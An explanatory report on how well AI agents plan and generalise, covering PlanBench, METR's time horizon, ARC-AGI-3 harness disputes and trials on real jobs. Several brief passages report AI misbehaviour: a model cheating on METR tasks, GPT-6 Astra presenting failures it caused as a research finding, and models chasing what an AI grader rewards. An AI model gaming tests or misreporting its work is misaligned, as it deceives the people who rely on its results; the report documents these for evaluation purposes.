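Companies that build AI agents differ on how much of its own planning a system must do to count as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, which requires only that a system accomplish tasks independently, with Anthropic's, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that calls a model at each stage could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, which requires a system that can change its own plan.

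A language model can write a task list for an audit as easily as for an office move, so nobody has to supply a recipe for each kind of project. But nothing guarantees that the steps can be carried out in the order listed. The model can put "carry in desks" before "lay floor", whereas a classical planner cannot schedule an action whose preconditions are not met in its description of the world.

An agent running the four-task project could fail in several ways. If the deadline appeared in an early message that the harness has since shortened, the agent may lose that constraint and count a finish on day 13 as a success. If C returns an empty file and the agent marks the task complete without noticing, the error will surface only in D, when there's no time left for a substitute. The agent could also stick to a plan that can no longer work, retrying C until its budget runs out. Conversely, an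 agent could keep switching between alternatives, and Tewari mentions safeguards that developers have proposed against this.

Missed errors do more damage in longer jobs. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the job, an agent completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. If it notices and fixes nine in ten errors, that rises to 90%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and real errors often aren't, but it shows why catching mistakes can matter more than making slightly fewer of them.

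Exploring before planning also helps. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared agents' plans for tasks on websites with plans written by people, before and after the agents had explored the sites. The agents completed significantly more of their subgoals with the plans they revised after exploring, even though fewer of those plans matched the human ones perfectly, so similarity to a human plan is a poor measure of whether a plan works. The share of perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal language.

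An agent can get this benefit without reconsidering its plan at every step. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replanned only when the partner's behaviour contradicted the agent's expectations. Other versions replanned every ten steps, whenever the partner finished something, or when a separate language model advised it. They could earn similar rewards only by replanning far more often.

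### The claim that language models cannot plan

In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published a workshop paper called *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. They and their co-workers later built PlanBench, a set of classical planning problems for language models. A typical problem comes from Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. An obfuscated version replaces the meaningful names with other words or random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Early models did badly on the plain problems, and some solved none of the obfuscated ones. Critics took this as evidence that the models were matching familiar patterns of text rather than reasoning about actions and their effects.

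That was a fair reading of the models of the time, but newer models have made it outdated. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new set includes problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools. Each received a formal description of the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem. A separate program checked every plan.

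| System | Solved, plain names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Recognising familiar domains doesn't seem to account for Gemini 3.1 Pro's success, though memory of similar problems might explain some of it. Even with random names, its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, such as a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. But it solved seven fewer problems in those domains when the names were changed, and also seven fewer in the other four.

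The best models can also solve nearly all of PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four of its problem sets without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse without help, but solved every problem in three of the four sets when it used a pipeline based on formal descriptions.

Classical planners keep some advantages. They usually solve these problems within seconds on one processor core, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips. Classical planners are also still much better at finding the shortest plan, which Corrêa and colleagues did not require. The language models' results vary widely by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 of the 45 about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

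So the general claim that language models can't plan is out of date. But these problems leave out most of what makes an office move hard. Their descriptions contain every relevant fact, actions always have their stated effects, nothing takes longer than expected, and the goal doesn't change.

### Tests that break the plan midway

Newer benchmarks add such trouble on purpose. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes 1,109 cases in which a model must write a whole plan before acting, and others in which it continues a half-finished job from a record of earlier actions and their results. A further 1,500 cases add two to ten tools that look relevant but aren't, and 300 cases test whether the model can recover when a tool is broken. Separating the cases helps to locate a weakness, since a model may be good at writing plans but poor at repairing them.

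Whether an agent completes a task may not show how well it recovers from disruptions. It may succeed because it never needed the broken tool, or find a good substitute and then fail at something unrelated. *When Tools Fail* (2026) therefore measures the share of tasks completed, the share of disruptions from which the agent recovered (whether or not it then completed the task), and the number of unnecessary tool calls it made while recovering. In the four-task project, an agent that tried six substitutes for C before finding the right one would have recovered, but in a real office each failed attempt might have taken a day.

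No single way of responding to disruption has worked best in every case. Tewari describes a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues in which travel-planning agents lost a planned resource, such as a flight. The agents either replanned the whole trip, repaired the plan level by level, or edited only the affected entries. Each method did best under some conditions. Replanning changed six to nine itinerary entries, while repair changed one or two, a difference that matters a good deal to a traveller who has already paid for hotels.

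Some disruptions are also harder to notice than others. A broken tool usually returns an error message, but if a rival removal firm halves its price partway through an office move, nothing prompts the agent to reconsider its plan, which still works but is no longer the cheapest.

### METR's time horizon

Planning puzzles are poor substitutes for jobs that take a person hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has agents attempt such jobs and measures each job's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time skilled people need for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

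METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt each task six times. A curve relates an agent's chance of success to the human time *t*:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If β is 1, an agent with a horizon of four hours should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half.

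According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so the horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

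In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and revised its estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its range.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
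| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about every 131 days measured from 2023. The 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, which is expected because errors compound.

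The intervals widened because fewer tasks remained that models could not do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating then made the measurements even less certain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11.3 hours in June 2026 if METR counted the runs in which it cheated as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

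The trend has proved more robust than the individual time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% once the analysis included people's failed attempts. But a constant doubling time doesn't mean constant progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that, for AI, tasks hardly get more difficult as the time they take people rises from two minutes to 30, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

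It is unclear how much these results show about generality, because most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ enormously between fields. In a list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. At that ratio, an agent with a four-hour horizon in software would manage visual tasks of only about two and a half to six minutes. METR also noted that people would delegate some work only if the success rate were above 98%, and that the test has too few tasks to measure horizons at 99%.

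METR's benchmark measures little of the kind of re-planning the four-task project required. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's account of how its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score them all, none involves other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals at work may change as people go along. Agents do have to repair plans in the longer tasks, for example when fixing one fault in a program exposes another, but rarely with a deadline to meet and a supplier waiting. The benchmark tracks a large and steady improvement at self-contained software work, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that it shows almost nothing of substance. But it can't support a claim about work in general.

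METR has started to address this by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations the models designed were useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

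Results on research tasks inside a company are another reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of what users can delegate. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents working without help in October 2026 completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on METR's software tasks should complete well over half of the tasks in each group.

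## Can AI work out an unfamiliar task by itself?

The AI tests described so far specified what the system had to achieve. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player gets neither the rules nor a description of how to win. Each run starts with a short message stating that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), whose designers include the AI researcher François Chollet, lists four abilities that its games require. The player must explore, because it can get information only by acting. It must model the game by turning what it sees into rules that predict what will happen next. It must also infer the goal, then plan a route to it and correct the plan when something unexpected happens. The player starts with neither the rules nor the goal, unlike the corridor robot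 that planned its own route, which had both from the start.

The games take place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between turns. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, list some of the rules of a game called BP35. Pressing left moves the character one cell if nothing is in the way, gravity can pull the character upwards, and clicking on a green support removes it. The player has to discover these rules and where the character is supposed to go.

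Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They also treated two games as too similar if a program solving both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its prize competition. These hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules.

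### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If a person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human actions to system actions penalises systems that try everything until something works. But the official test stops a system at five times the human baseline, so the system that needs 100 actions would be stopped after 50 and score nothing. Later levels carry more weight, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think between moves for as long as its budget lasts.

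Accounts of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it three weeks after launching ARC-AGI-3. Under the original rule, described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and no level could score above 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median among first-time players who completed the level and raised the cap to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. The median was still the baseline in October, according to *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness that works from images of the games. Every result from May 2026 onwards therefore compares AI with a typical player who completed the level rather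 than one of the best.

The typical person who finishes a game is still better than the typical player. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco and kept a game only if at least two people finished it, which is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. In its data for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. People had to stop after 30 minutes at most, a limit that did not apply to the models.

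### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the leading models, at 0.37%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their replays and reasoning records to find out why they scored so low.

The models usually noticed what an action did but failed to infer how the game worked. In a game about dipping a container in paint, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move that one key turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container before dipping it to copy the target pattern. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, when the task was to match combinations of keys. Finishing a level could also mislead them. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game while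 wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, then carried this belief into the second level and never recovered.

Scores rose quickly over the summer. The table lists the public and semi-private games separately and gives each model's best score in each type of harness. The standard harness lets a model carry only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other type also keeps the model's private reasoning. The figures come mainly from ARC Prize's reports and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Those for the last three models come from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

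| Model | Date (2026) | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | semi-private | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | semi-private | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
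| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list does not name the harness Claude Fable 5.2 used to score 97.7%, but it cannot be the standard one, with which the model scored 81.2%.

Several well-known comparisons mix up these columns. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large gain for eight weeks. With reasoning kept, the nearest comparison is Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 38.3%, which probably understates the improvement because Astra was playing harder games.

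OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, by 38.3% to 30.2%, but these scores don't establish which model was better. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a difference in harness, but the games differed too, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the public games even in the standard harness.

The ability is also far from universal among new models. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, according to ARC Prize.

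### Does the memory belong to the system?

To show that some software clearly shouldn't count, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. At first it excluded all harnesses from the official scores, citing this sort of concern and arguing that a future AGI would not need task-specific help.

The foundation's main evidence was an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. The foundation concluded that success on games the researchers had seen does not carry over to unseen ones. The example doesn't quite support this, because neither game was among the original three. It shows that a harness can help greatly on one new game and not at all on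 another.

OpenAI objected instead to the official harness deleting GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 43 pictures of the game if each cell of the grid takes one character. OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Together they nearly tripled the score on the public games and reduced the text the model produced to about a sixth.

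Chollet largely accepted the argument. In his reply, which The Decoder quotes, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, and thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has published scores both from its standard harness and from a "provider adapter" that uses each company's own memory features.

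TNW doubts that the higher score should be credited to the model, because an assembled system achieved the 99.9%. Its best evidence is that memory made more difference than extra thinking. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

That shows how much the memory matters, but not that it is outside help. As with the office worker's projects, the test is whether someone prepared the harness for the new task. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, and the same features support ordinary work. A human tester also remembers what she was thinking on the previous move. General-purpose memory is therefore part of the system, and the adapter score is the relevant measure of whether the system can work out an unfamiliar task by itself.

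The standard score measures a narrower skill, which is deciding what to write down when everything else will be lost. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort but 35.2% with no reasoning, perhaps because a model that does not reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps. The ranking of models also depends on this skill. GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest in the adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness.

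### How Astra modelled the games

GPT-6 Astra's notes are very different from the confused theories of the spring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a compact notation, somewhere between algebra and computer code, that the model invented as it played. In one game it recorded the lengths of coloured parts, the coordinates of the control that changed each one, and the order in which to change them. In another it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way the player faced. Opus 4.7 had known what the keys did in the painting game but had no such record of how to combine them.

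In a separate trial, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a harness that also let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. These checks are stronger evidence of a working model than the notes are, because they can expose errors that go unnoticed in precise-looking notes. But people in the study had no such tools, so the trial's results can't be compared with theirs.

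In the adapter run at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6%. It used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need much more exploration than people. Instead, once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually needs about as few actions as a person.

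Taking fewer actions does not mean using less effort. The testers earned five dollars for each game they finished and nothing extra for saving moves, so they had little reason to stop and think when they could get the answer by pressing a key. The score did not penalize the model for thinking, but that thinking was expensive. The model's 99.9% run cost 18,817 dollars, or about 340 dollars a game, while ARC Prize paid people about 13 dollars per game attempted, before bonuses.

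Liu and colleagues studied how people and models learn the public games by asking 64 people to think aloud while playing, then comparing 144 successful human games with published records of AI agents. In half of the human games, the player described some rule only roughly, for example that an enemy "follows" them. Such descriptions appeared in 14% of the agents' 119 successful games, and agents often gave exact coordinates and timings. People explored without a specific idea in mind more often than agents did, though both groups also tested hypotheses. After accepting a false rule, people corrected it in 11 of 15 cases, and agents did so in 451 of 593.

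These figures describe only successful games, and people don't say everything they think, so the difference in the number of errors means little. Early recognition of the rules is more informative. The agents correctly recognised between 7% and 11% of the rules before seeing them operate, compared with 4% for people. One agent recognised a game as similar to peg solitaire, and another compared a different game to the puzzle Lights Out. The games are evidently more familiar than their designers intended, at least to a system that has read about many other games.

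Developers could also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the correct number code for the puzzles' colours without being given it. A model can't memorise the answers to ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, but it can practise the format, which had been public for months before GPT-6 Astra came out. The scores alone can't show how much such practice contributed.

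### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

Chollet argued at the launch that a true AGI would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, since ordinary people can. By this argument, passing the test is necessary for AGI, but a system that passes may still lack other abilities people have. ARC Prize had said before any model came close that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this when GPT-6 Astra succeeded, even as OpenAI announced an AGI era.

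Its reasons are that the games are narrow in scope and format, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal. People who finish a game typically do so in about eight minutes. A player who reaches the next level knows at once that it has done the right thing. An office move gives no such quick feedback, and the landlord and builders act without waiting for the worker's next turn.

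Another reason for caution is that a narrow system can also score highly. Tufa Labs won the prize competition's ARC-AGI-3 track in December with 72.56%, using a system built for the contest that can run without an internet connection. The system was made for one family of games, but it did well on games it had never seen. Its score is not directly comparable with those of the commercial models, which played a different hidden set. The case for GPT-6 Astra's generality therefore has to rest partly on the same model's ability to write software and prove theorems.

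ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of only applying known ones. Liu and colleagues would make the next games harder by giving them rules that contradict familiar expectations and goals that take many experiments and intermediate steps to reach.

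## Does competence carry over to unrelated real projects?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have different rules, but they share a grid, a few keys and a clear way of winning. Paid jobs have much less in common, and in 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed them as the test of human-level AI. To pass his *employment test*, a system must be able to do the jobs people do for pay. His examples included convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks the employment test as harder than the tests of making coffee in an unfamiliar house and earning a university degree by attending classes.

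A job is better evidence of generality than a list of exams. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that examiners design tests to tell people apart, so they take for granted the abilities everyone shares. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can presumably also notice a missing attachment and remember what a client said last week. Examiners don't test for these abilities because hardly any candidate would fail. An AI system might pass the exam and still lack them, which an employer would soon notice. Developers can also prepare a system for a known syllabus, but preparing one for thousands of jobs is much harder.

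The test doesn't cover unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children, or specify how much teaching a system may have before it starts. A system without a body would also fail as a cleaner, however intelligent it is. Davis adds that a new technology often transforms a process instead of doing what people did. Electronic signatures replaced many courier trips, although the software can't do what a courier does, such as ride a bicycle. The disappearance of a job therefore doesn't prove that a machine can do it as a person would.

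Nobody has run the full test, partly because nobody has a complete list of what jobs involve. Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (2026) describes a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET, the standard US database of occupations. Existing tests also cluster in a few kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that benchmarks properly cover at least one task in 208 of 923 occupations, including 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

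### Trials on real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Each score was the share of requirements met from a list that Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

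Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of those pieces of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager reading the report would have to find the mistake themselves.

A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They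 also preferred their own output to better human work, so self-review would not have caught the problem.

"None on any task" is less absolute than it sounds, because Epoch had dropped one task before publishing the October results. The task was to make basic charts, and Epoch dropped it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes every task that a model masters, only the tasks that models still fail will be left.

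OpenAI's figures come from a much larger body of work, though all of it inside one company. OpenAI estimated that success rates rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. The table adds the broader categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), which may overlap with the specific tasks.

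| Work at OpenAI | Type of figure | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | specific task | 79% |
| Communication | category | 69% |
| Analysis | category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | specific task | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | specific task | 25% |

An agent that can watch a training run but usually fails to launch one would not pass as a colleague, but it can still be very valuable. A person can check and finish its work, so it may still change how much a team gets done. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

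Language models can now do some physical work too, at least in simulation. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% and Fable 5.1 27.6%. Fable 5.2 also beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots. This is good evidence that competence carries over, since operating a robot arm is very different from writing text, but it doesn't show that a model could do a housekeeper's work in real homes.

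### Why scores for paid work differ so much

Agents' Last Exam covers long professional assignments across the economy. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

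Models did far worse on GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released the same month. Its 206 tasks come from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. One finance task simulates the purchase of about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best score at launch was 12% and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by late November, though *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) rated it bad at software engineering.

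Part of the gap comes from the choice of work. Kan and colleagues left out fields such as government and real estate to track the work where the best models matter most. They criticise Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET. That criticism is reasonable for someone deciding what to buy, but a wide spread of ordinary work helps when judging generality.

The scoring rule matters at least as much. The November comparison on Agents' Last Exam gave partial credit. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and a system meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit it scores 90%, but it meets all 20 in only 12% of projects. A similar gap appeared in June 2026 on AA-Briefcase, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis built from 91 tasks in projects that would take weeks. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements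 but met all of them on just 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. An employer's standard usually falls between these two rules, because some missing requirements take a minute to add and others make the whole report worthless.

### Jaggedness

*Jaggedness* means being strong at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder. In *AI #196*, from late November 2026, the blogger Zvi celebrated Claude and Levent Alpoge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. In the same issue, Zvi called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

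The closest match to the office worker's year of unrelated projects is an informal trial in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gave one model, Claude Fable 5.2, a series of jobs that its developer had not prepared it for. Switching it to each new job took a few sentences. It turned a small programmable keyboard into a games console without public instructions, by reading the code of the apps that control the keyboard. Told to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issue of a newsletter for equipment sales reps. It rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It also found a research question about company registration fees, located the data and wrote the paper.

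The main weakness was judgement. The first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The research paper grew to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. The model also never properly preregistered the study, as Mollick had requested. Mollick stopped the business before it opened, so the trial doesn't show whether Fable could have run it. He calls the result "Jagged AGI", using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. The trial is good evidence that one system can make serious attempts at very different projects, but weak evidence about reliability, because it had one enthusiastic user and no human doing the same jobs for comparison.

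One proposed cause of jaggedness is what developers train on. Systems with similar designs have different strengths, which suggests that training choices matter. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Training text can also teach misleading shortcuts. Early in 2026, someone asked leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports that 42 of 53 models said to walk, even though the car has to get there too. A later study of six open models found that the short distance influenced the answer at least 8.7 times as much as the purpose of the trip did. People write much more about walking short distances than about needing to bring the car to a car wash.

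A second explanation is that models improve fastest where success is easy to check. Much of their later training works by trial and error, so each attempt has to be judged. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. It has no such check for whether a newsletter is dull. Developers can have another model grade the newsletter, but then the first model learns to produce what the grader scores highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi sees this effect in GPT-6.2 Astra, complaining that it solves extremely hard problems and pursues whatever an AI grader would reward, yet often misreads what the user wanted.

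Epoch's trial fits this account, since the models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. OpenAI's table fits it badly, because agents did much better at communication than at writing code that serves models, even though code is supposed to be easy to check. Perhaps a small program is easy to check but a change to a huge running system isn't, because the change can pass every test and still slow the service down. If so, success depends on whether the available checks capture everything the employer needs, and "coding" is too broad a category to predict it.

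Ease of checking affects benchmarks as well as models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark designers favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out the messier parts of work. This applies to METR's time horizon in particular. A task can also be messy because nobody has supplied the facts. GDPval, an earlier OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, put all the necessary details in the prompt, while the GDPx finance task leaves the model to find them among 2,000 files. Models may look uneven across occupations partly because of a single weakness in finding out what matters.

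### Learning on the job

The office worker is more useful in her third year than in her first week. By then she knows that the director hates pie charts, that one supplier's invoices always contain the same mistake, and whom to ask about leases. Most of this isn't written down. If such knowledge is much of what an employer pays for, a system that retains nothing from one day to the next can't replace her, however capable it is.

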